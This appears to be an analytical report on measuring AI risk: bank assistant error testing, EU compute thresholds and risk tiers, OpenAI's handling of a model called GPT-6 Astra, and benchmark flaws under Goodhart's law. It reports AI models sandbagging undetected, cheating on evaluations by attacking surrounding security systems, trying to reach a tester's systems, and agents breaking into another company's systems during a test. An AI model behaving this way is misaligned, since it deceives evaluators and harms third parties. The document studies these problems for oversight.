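The two thresholds are consistent. If the assistant answers all 3,000 questions without an error, its true error rate is probably below 0.1%. At 0.1%, 20,000 fee answers a month would include 20 errors, or two per 10,000 conversations. As with the exam essays, this estimate holds only if the questions are independent and resemble real use.

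The bank also needs to define its scoring metric carefully. Many testers use a metric called faithfulness, which compares an answer with a source document. AI Verify Foundation warns that faithfulness can mean either that the document supports the answer or only that the document doesn't contradict it. Suppose the assistant says that transfers are free for students, but the fee schedule doesn't mention students. The answer would fail under the first definition and could pass under the second, so the bank should use the first. Neither definition would catch an answer that gives the correct monthly fee but omits the charge for a card, so the test set needs complete expected answers.

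Once the assistant is in use, a script can compare every amount it quotes with the fee schedule, and staff can confirm the suspected errors. To find omissions, which the script would miss, staff could also read 500 randomly chosen fee conversations each month. This sample would very likely reveal a serious failure, but it is too small to measure a slight one well or to enforce the threshold by itself. If the error rate were 0.1%, staff would find no errors in 61% of months. If it rose to 1%, they would find none in less than 1% of months.

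The bank must also repeat the test when fees change. If it raises its transfer fee and the assistant still quotes the old one, the answer is wrong even though the model hasn't changed. IMDA recommends new tests after significant changes to an application, at scheduled reviews and when user feedback reveals a gap in the original tests.

### Process and outcome indicators

The bank's KPI for fee errors is an outcome indicator, because it counts something that hurts customers. Many organisations rely more on process indicators, which count what the organisation does. A typical one is the share of AI systems assessed before release, which would be 95% if the bank had assessed 38 of its 40 systems.

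An auditor can verify that figure in an afternoon with the list of systems and the 38 reports. The number of harmful errors is much harder to verify, because someone must first define harm and then find errors that customers didn't notice. Suppose the assistant makes 50 harmful errors in 100,000 conversations, or five per 10,000. If the bank counts only complaints, and one affected customer in ten complains, it will report 0.5 per 10,000 and appear well within its threshold of two. The reported rate would fall further if the bank made it harder to complain.

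The 95% figure, however, is a poor measure of harm. It would be the same whether the assessments took a month or ten minutes, and whether the two unassessed systems sort the post or quote fees to customers. The bank could reach 100% by rushing the last two assessments or by deciding that those systems don't count as AI, much as New York employers can decide that a hiring tool is outside the law.

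Process indicators are still necessary, since the bank has no outcomes to count before release and can't wait for rare, severe ones to occur afterwards. They can also support an outcome indicator. For example, a report of 0.5 errors per 10,000 conversations is much more credible if the bank also reports that it checked every quoted amount. An auditor should ask for the error rate, the share of conversations checked and how they were checked.

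### Early tests of two newer tools

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University present a prototype designed to help assessors from outside the team that built the system examine process and outcomes together. It has a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of development, interview questions for each of these people, a rubric for scoring the process and its results, and a template for the final report. The researchers call this "assurance" rather than auditing because it can begin during development and is meant to help the team improve the system.

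The researchers applied the prototype to a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the prototype is usable in different organisations and can find problems specific to a system. But they applied it themselves in both cases, so it is unclear how well other assessors would do, and the experts could only say how useful the prototype seemed. Kim and colleagues define effectiveness as a causal link between using the framework and achieving the desired effect, such as diagnosing a problem. Two cases without a comparison can't establish that link, and the researchers say they need larger and longer studies.

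They also rely on the "widely accepted premise" that a better process leads to better outcomes, and don't claim to show that it does. The premise is reasonable, but every process indicator depends on it. To test it, researchers would have to follow many systems for years and compare each system's process score with the harm it caused.

The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator is open-source software for combining results from different tests. It is designed for the EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) set out 11 requirements for such software, including a common data format, a tamper-evident log and separate views for lawyers and engineers. They rated AI Verify as the closest existing tool in purpose, but found no documented way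 for it to combine results from arbitrary outside tools. They chose the criteria to suit EU sandboxes and also rated their own software on them, so the comparison is better evidence of what AI Verify lacks for that use than of its overall quality.

Buscemi and colleagues tried part of the Configurator on an Italian start-up's assistant, which helps companies write the privacy assessments that EU data protection law requires. One test measured how well the assistant completed these assessments in different languages. The other, a public benchmark called StrongREJECT, measured its resistance to malicious prompts. The first run revealed weaknesses, so the developers added safeguards. A later run showed an "observable" improvement, but the paper gives no figures for either run. If the developers knew the benchmark's prompts by then, the later result may overstate how well the safeguards would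 stop new attacks.

The results became an appendix to the sandbox's official exit report, so the software produced something the supervisors could use. But the team ran both tests outside the Configurator, imported the results, and produced no audit logs. The trial therefore supports the claim that the software can combine and present results, but not yet that an authority could use it to detect tampering.

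The trial also showed that technical, legal and subject experts interpret the same results differently, even when the format is shared. Buscemi and colleagues point out that a company that helps choose the tests can make its product look good by leaving some out, without reporting anything false. This weakness applies equally to AI Verify's pilot. The Configurator lists the chosen tests in the report, so an authority can see what is missing, and the authority can require a minimum set from the start. For the bank's assistant, that set would have to include questions about charges that customers don't know to ask about.

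## Frontier models: from training compute to risk tiers

A bank knows what its assistant is for and can write test questions to match, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use. The harms that most worry legislators, such as a large cyberattack, are also too rare to measure by counting incidents. The EU's AI Act therefore starts from the amount of computing used in training. If a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, the law presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then has the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

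### A number that is easy to count

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly over the threshold. The developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

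Regulators can accept training compute as an indicator because it applies the same way to every company, is available before release and shows up in records of chip and electricity use. Engineers calculate it anyway to plan their budgets, and it doesn't vary from one run to the next as a test score does. People can disagree about what to count, such as the compute used to generate training data, but a 20% disagreement matters only for models close to the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider can argue that it exceptionally does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other criteria, including benchmark results.

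However, training compute becomes a less reliable indicator of capability over time. Suppose better algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. Three years after one developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, another could match its performance with 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth of the threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more models with unremarkable capabilities will cross the threshold.

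A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once, and none of this computing counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether the model, released in September 2026, could break into a web browser. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subordinate agents, and the first success took 29 hours.

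A company's newer model can be more capable than its predecessor despite using less training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the older and weaker model. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. The threshold is also subject to Goodhart's law, because a developer can stop training just below it and use the rest of its budget for reasoning at run time. Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, but it is a weak predictor of what the examination will find.

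### Adding capability triggers and safety benchmarks

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes basing the classification on tests instead. He wrote the study as an outside expert for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. His "dual-trigger" framework combines capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, with safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it does something harmful.

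To limit the cost, every general-purpose model would first take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Most models that scored low and showed no warning signs would need no further testing. Stronger models, and any intended for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take expensive tests for particular risks, such as help with biological weapons. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the thresholds, and Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks every six months.

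He is less clear about how the two triggers combine. He wants to catch models that are not among the strongest but are easy to misuse, which suggests either trigger should be enough. But he also recommends classifying models on "a combination" of high capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. If a regulator required both, a very capable model that behaved well in the tests would escape duties that the Act now imposes for capability alone. That model might behave worse later, especially if the developer released it openly and somebody retrained it to stop refusing requests.

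Letting either trigger suffice would avoid this, but the safety threshold would then need to be set carefully. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time on AI Luminate, a benchmark that tests resistance to dangerous or illegal requests. A strict pass mark could therefore include many small models that are not capable of causing a disaster.

He also concedes that safety benchmarks are immature. Prandi and colleagues examined six public benchmarks and found no questions on evading human oversight. Vanschoren's main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which is another capability measure because it tracks the length of tasks an AI agent can complete. His proposal is better as a plan for spending a testing budget than as a formula that the Commission could adopt now.

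### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lets the provider decide whether it is safe enough to release, but prescribes how to prepare for that decision. Its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by independent experts (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025), covers four main risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

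For each risk, the provider defines systemic risk tiers, levels of capability that would make serious harm more likely. A tier for cyberattacks might begin where a model can attack well-protected systems by itself. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can currently do. The provider also needs acceptance criteria, rules for deciding whether the risk that remains after safeguards is tolerable. Under Commitment 4, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the provider must then decide on that basis whether to continue development, release or use.

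The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose the level themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't adjust it just before a launch. Singapore's IMDA recommends the same safeguard for ordinary applications, where the risks are much smaller.

The acceptance decision must include a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model will do in use. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and better prompts and tools have typically added up to 15 percentage points after release. The provider should act once the model solves 45%. Choosing the margin requires judgement, but a provider can at least compare it with how much earlier models improved after release.

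Commitment 8 of the Code also requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for risk within the company, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In practice, that could mean a board committee that supervises the process, executives who manage the risk from each model, a risk officer who checks their work as it proceeds, and an auditor who tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate. The people concerned must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An executive responsible for cyber risk, for example, can't manage it properly without computing time for tests.

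OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public summary of how the company applies the Code. It assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited but doesn't name who holds the other three responsibilities. It sets out three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, and loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach there exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory.

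### Pairing a risk threshold with a safeguard

A risk tier is useful only if entering it changes what the company has to do. SaferAI, a French non-profit working on AI risk management, has proposed a framework that pairs every threshold for a key risk indicator with a threshold for a control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach the paired one. The company sets the two together so that the remaining risk stays within its stated tolerance.

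The invented figures below show how this could work for cyberattacks. Suppose 1,000 criminals a year seriously try to misuse a model, and the company will tolerate at most one major attack every two years.

| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criminals who would succeed with the model's full help | 2% | 10% |
| Major attacks a year without safeguards | 20 | 100 |
| Share of criminals the safeguards must stop | 97.5% | 99.5% |

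The next model makes criminals five times as likely to succeed, so the safeguards must let through no more than a fifth as many. Engineers can test the first and last rows, though neither test will be exact. The number of criminals is an estimate, and the tolerance is a value judgement. The calculation also counts each criminal only once, so the safeguards must withstand repeated attempts by the same person.

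OpenAI pairs capabilities with safeguards in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity:

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
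| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard |

Under the framework, staff must also choose how to measure each safeguard and set a threshold for its effectiveness, which is close to what SaferAI recommends, but the framework doesn't include those thresholds. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is fair for the safeguards, but the capability levels are firmer. In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the higher level for the first time.

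### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began with automated tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thought the result might be inflated because Astra could have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and attacked with another that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

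Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last three tests in this table. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous model.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding programs without their source code (SRE-Bench, four tries) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking components like those in OpenAI's own systems (Sandbox Bench) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
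| The hardest "Elite" tasks in FrontierCyber | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without giving hints. It broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

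None of these results settles whether Astra is Critical. The definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so someone relying on its results alone could have argued that Astra was still at the High level. OpenAI concluded from all the evidence that Astra was Critical, the more cautious reading and the more expensive one for the company.

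The system card gives cut-off scores for the biology tests but not for the cyber tests. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds", and reaching one prompts a closer look. Astra scored 48.4% on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, above the threshold of 36.4%, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in a group of 12. For three newer tests of advanced biology, OpenAI drew on a survey of 14 outside experts and admits that setting a threshold is difficult. It also retired an older protein test, partly because an identifier containing "single_true" had let some versions of the model infer that each question had one right answer, a problem that a precise threshold would not have fixed.

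OpenAI began restricting its work before it had determined whether Critical capabilities were present. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule them out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. That pause was also a response to an incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

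OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and released Astra two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Other users got a model that refuses more requests, with software that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

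There is some evidence that the safeguards have improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

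*Path to Astra* doesn't state what refusal rate the model had to reach, though, so 91.5% shows an improvement but not whether it is enough. It is also unclear how OpenAI applied its own rule for the Critical level. In 2025 it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described changes to the framework as future work. *Path to Astra* explains what the safeguards have to achieve, such as robustly preventing attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, but gives no measurable standard. An outsider can't tell from these documents whether OpenAI wrote a standard and then met it, or built the best safeguards it could and judged them sufficient.

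### When a company cannot rule out a danger

On 7 August, OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra was below the Critical threshold, although it had not shown that Astra had crossed it. OpenAI describes this as a form of safety margin, under which it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. The burden of proof is therefore on showing that the model is below the threshold.

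Astra solved none of Irregular's seven Elite tasks, but with so few tasks, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is still about 35%. The result would ordinarily mean that Astra has not been shown to be capable of attacking the hardest targets. A company that has to rule that capability out would need many more tasks or some other evidence.

This rule makes sense when missing a danger would be far worse than a false alarm. It also gives companies a reason to test well, since an inconclusive result leads to the stricter safeguards. But how strict the rule is depends on what the company counts as "ruling out" a capability. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and prompts. Taken literally, that means no test result could rule out a capability, so someone must still decide how far below the threshold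 a result must fall.

Low scores may also become less trustworthy as models improve. The OpenAI system card reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI did not claim that Astra had hidden its abilities in the cyber tests, but a regulator should still want evidence beyond a low score from a model that can do this.

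The rule also needs to specify which duties begin at once, including which work must stop on suspicion and which can continue until the company has reached a verdict. If OpenAI had treated Astra as fully Critical from 7 August, its framework would have required a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. Instead, OpenAI paused part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. That may have been reasonable, since the company needed to run the model to test it and its safeguards.

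### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a threshold that is met if AI causes a sustained twofold acceleration in the company's own research. A company whose models speed up the development of their successors may produce new dangers faster than it can find and control them. OpenAI has a similar worry but sets one of its thresholds higher. A model reaches its Critical level for self-improvement if, for several months, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

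A company can easily measure how much code its models write or how much faster its engineers complete a task, but neither figure measures how much faster research gets done. Suppose that writing code takes half of a research project's time, and AI makes it five times as fast. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6, of the original time, so it is 1.67 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast, because everything else, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would take as long as before.

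Working out how much of the acceleration is "attributable" to AI is harder. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 15 points a year on some index of capability and now improve by 30. The rate has doubled, but the company has also bought more chips and hired more researchers. If those changes alone would have raised progress to 20 points, AI accounts for an acceleration of 30/20, or 1.5. The 20 is a judgement about what would have happened without AI's contribution. If well-informed people's estimates range from 14 to 22, the acceleration due to AI is between 1.4 and 2.1, and the company can't tell from the index whether it has crossed the threshold.

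Under a "cannot rule out" rule, that range would count as crossing the threshold, because its upper end is above 2. If the rule instead required proof that the value had reached 2, the same data would lead to no action. The choice between these rules could easily matter more than whether the threshold is 2 or 2.5, so a company should state its rule alongside the threshold.

The word "sustained" keeps Anthropic from reacting to one unusually good quarter, but it also makes the indicator slow. If Anthropic waited six months to confirm that its pace of progress had doubled, it would have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace before it acted. OpenAI's framework calls its measure of speed a lagging indicator for this reason, and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent that is better at research than any human.

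Direct tests of research skills can give an earlier warning, although they leave out much of what researchers do. One OpenAI test uses 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which OpenAI judged to be below its indicative threshold for High self-improvement capability. A developer could act on such a result before its record of progress shows any acceleration. An outside regulator would probably find both the test results and the record of progress hard to check, because they depend on confidential experiments and on the company's account of how its researchers work.

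### Who should set the thresholds

The best argument for letting companies set these thresholds is that nobody else could have done it in time. OpenAI reached a verdict on Astra 25 days after its first public warning, whereas the European standard on accuracy may take years. The developer also has the unreleased model, the people who built it and records of its earlier mistakes. And a company will not necessarily interpret its rules in its own favor, since OpenAI chose the interpretation that delayed its product.

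The Code's drafters could also build on existing company practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft of the chapter with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The paper doesn't treat these passages as evidence of legal compliance, and a company may describe a practice better than it carries it out. But engineers are more likely to accept a duty that resembles something they already do.

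However, a company has an interest in which tier its model is assigned. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that setting measurable tiers in advance stops companies from using their discretion around the time of release. This is true of how a tier is worded, but much less true of how it is applied, because OpenAI's decisions rest on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and words such as "many" and "hardened" leave a lot of room for interpretation. A company can also change the wording. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so the public would learn of a weaker threshold after it took effect.

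The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it says so publicly, and if its safeguards remain better than the competitor's. Even with these conditions, regulators may object, since they would hardly let a car maker weaken its brakes because a rival had sold cars with worse ones.

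Different companies' thresholds are also hard to compare, and even one company may use several definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to satisfy laws in California and the EU, covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it could apply to risks too small for the Preparedness Framework.

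Outside audits can deal with part of the conflict of interest. Illinois has imposed outside audits on frontier developers, whereas OpenAI's frameworks let the company decide when a model or its safeguards warrant outside testing. An auditor with access to internal records could find out when OpenAI specified its Critical standard, what protection that standard required and whether Astra's safeguards met it before release. The auditor would not need to publish details that could help attackers. However, an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework will not catch a lax threshold, so somebody also has to review the thresholds themselves.

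In the EU that task falls to the Commission, which on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's release, gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The Code is voluntary, so departing from it doesn't in itself break the law. The Commission would have to show that the provider had failed in its duties under the Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. That would be fairly easy if the provider had run no evaluations, and much harder if it had run dozens and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

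The Commission could ask early on whether OpenAI's cyber tiers comply with the Code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The highest of the three tiers in OpenAI's governance framework has almost the same wording as the Critical level, so Astra appears to have reached the top of the scale. If so, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier or justify another criterion. This question is easier to handle because the Commission could raise it without deciding how many cyberattacks are acceptable.

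The European Commission's report on Commitment 8 of the Code, published on 28 October 2026, adds guidance on responsibility. It discusses how to interpret the four roles and gives providers a detailed checklist. An official can use the checklist to verify that a named person owns the cyber risk and has the resources to manage it, but the Commission will have to judge from the evidence on each model whether that person has chosen a defensible threshold.

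## Coding benchmarks and time horizons: what happens when scores become targets

Decisions about frontier models depend partly on test scores. If a score can delay a release, the developer has a reason to change it without making the model safer, and Goodhart's law predicts that the score will become worse evidence. The best-documented AI examples come from coding benchmarks and from tests of how long a task an AI agent can complete. Their scores have been misleading for several reasons, and a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

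### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect measure. Suppose *M* is a system's score on a safety test, *G* is its true safety, and the difference between them is noise, such as a lucky choice of questions. *G* and the noise are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Among systems that score 3, the average true value is then:

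E[*G* | *M* = 3] = 3 × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(noise)) = 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5

A tester who knows only the total has no reason to attribute more of it to safety than to luck, so the tester attributes half to each. Only about 2% of the systems that score 3 have a true value of 3 or more.

A regulator who knows how noisy the test is can correct for this by halving the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, therefore says this form of Goodhart's law seems the easiest to beat. The system with the highest score is still the best choice. But neither point holds for every kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, then among the top scorers, a higher score can indicate a lower true value. A model that finds the answer key could produce such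 an enormous error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm beyond its design limit. A coding benchmark can fail similarly. When models solve only a fifth of the tasks, a better score probably means better programming. Once they solve nearly all the fair tasks, only the faulty ones remain, and a model can raise its score further only through luck, memorization or cheating.

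Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to reach a goal by increasing a feature that accompanies it but doesn't cause it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The exam software that rewarded long essays had the same flaw.

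Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims manipulates the measure. In AI testing, that can be a company or the model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect it in its experiments, because the models were too weak to attempt it. By 2026, every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

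*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that the regressional one doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically right, because Goodhart's own example involved an attempt at control, whereas in the regressional case a score of 3 overstates safety even if nobody has tried to raise it. A regulator still needs to consider both categories, because a statistical correction for luck won't account for an opponent who changes tactics.

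### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and writes a change. It succeeds if the change passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 older tasks for fairness.

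By early 2026, the best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the task didn't mention. One correct fix would fail unless the model happened to name a new function "get_annotation".
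- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, so it comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that limit.

Some models could solve tasks because they remembered the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that appears in the project's later release notes but not in the task. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

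OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized any of the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. The audit didn't establish how many tasks each model had seen in training or how much this raised its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within months it had audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI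 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

An 80.3% pass rate leaves only about 144 tasks unsolved, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes, but the reviewing agents named this as the main fault in only about 30. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were missing or misleading. It may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original code. Either way, the pass rate doesn't measure the share of programming problems the model can solve.

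OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history. However, OpenAI published examples that other engineers can check, and its later audit contradicted its own advice. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Faulty tests and gaming

People often describe all these problems as gaming, but they have different causes and can push a score in opposite directions.

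| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Test too strict | It requires a function name that the task doesn't mention | Too low |
| Test too weak | It accepts an incomplete fix | Too high |
| Exposure in training | The model remembers the published fix | Too high |
| Cheating during the test | The model extracts the hidden answer | Too high |

Only cheating during the test is clearly gaming. A model can be exposed to the answers in training by accident, since the tasks come from public code that many developers train on. OpenAI's audit doesn't show that any company trained on the answers deliberately. A regulator who treated every inflated score as fraud would accuse some companies unfairly, and one who punished low scores might penalise correct code.

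It is less clear how often strict tests reject correct code in practice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that among 27 tasks on which the tests had rejected the code, the maintainers found the code valid in only one. The sample is small, so the true share could be as high as 19%. The two results are compatible if models that fail a task with a faulty test have usually made a real mistake as well.

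Faulty tests can also encourage gaming, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible one. AISI once set up a hacking test incorrectly, so no model could solve it. The model it was testing kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

### Problems beyond coding

Researchers have found similar problems in many other fields. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 critical studies for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and gives nine reasons for caution, including poor documentation, weak construct validity and commercial pressure to report high scores.

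A program that seemed good at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a drain, and the program's performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains. A hospital needs the diagnosis before anyone inserts a drain, so the benchmark rewarded a skill with little medical value.

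Eriksson and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 on problems from a programming competition website. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of those published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier ones. In another study, only nine of 30 models had any report on how much their training and test data overlapped.

Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks and left out most papers that only introduced or used one, so their review can't show how common these flaws are. It is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much a regulator should distrust a typical score.

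A safety benchmark may mostly measure general capability. In a 2024 study, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlate closely with general capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. If the correlation between a safety score and general capability were 0.9, capability would account for 81% of the variation in the safety score. A company could then improve its safety score by training a larger model, without doing any safety work.

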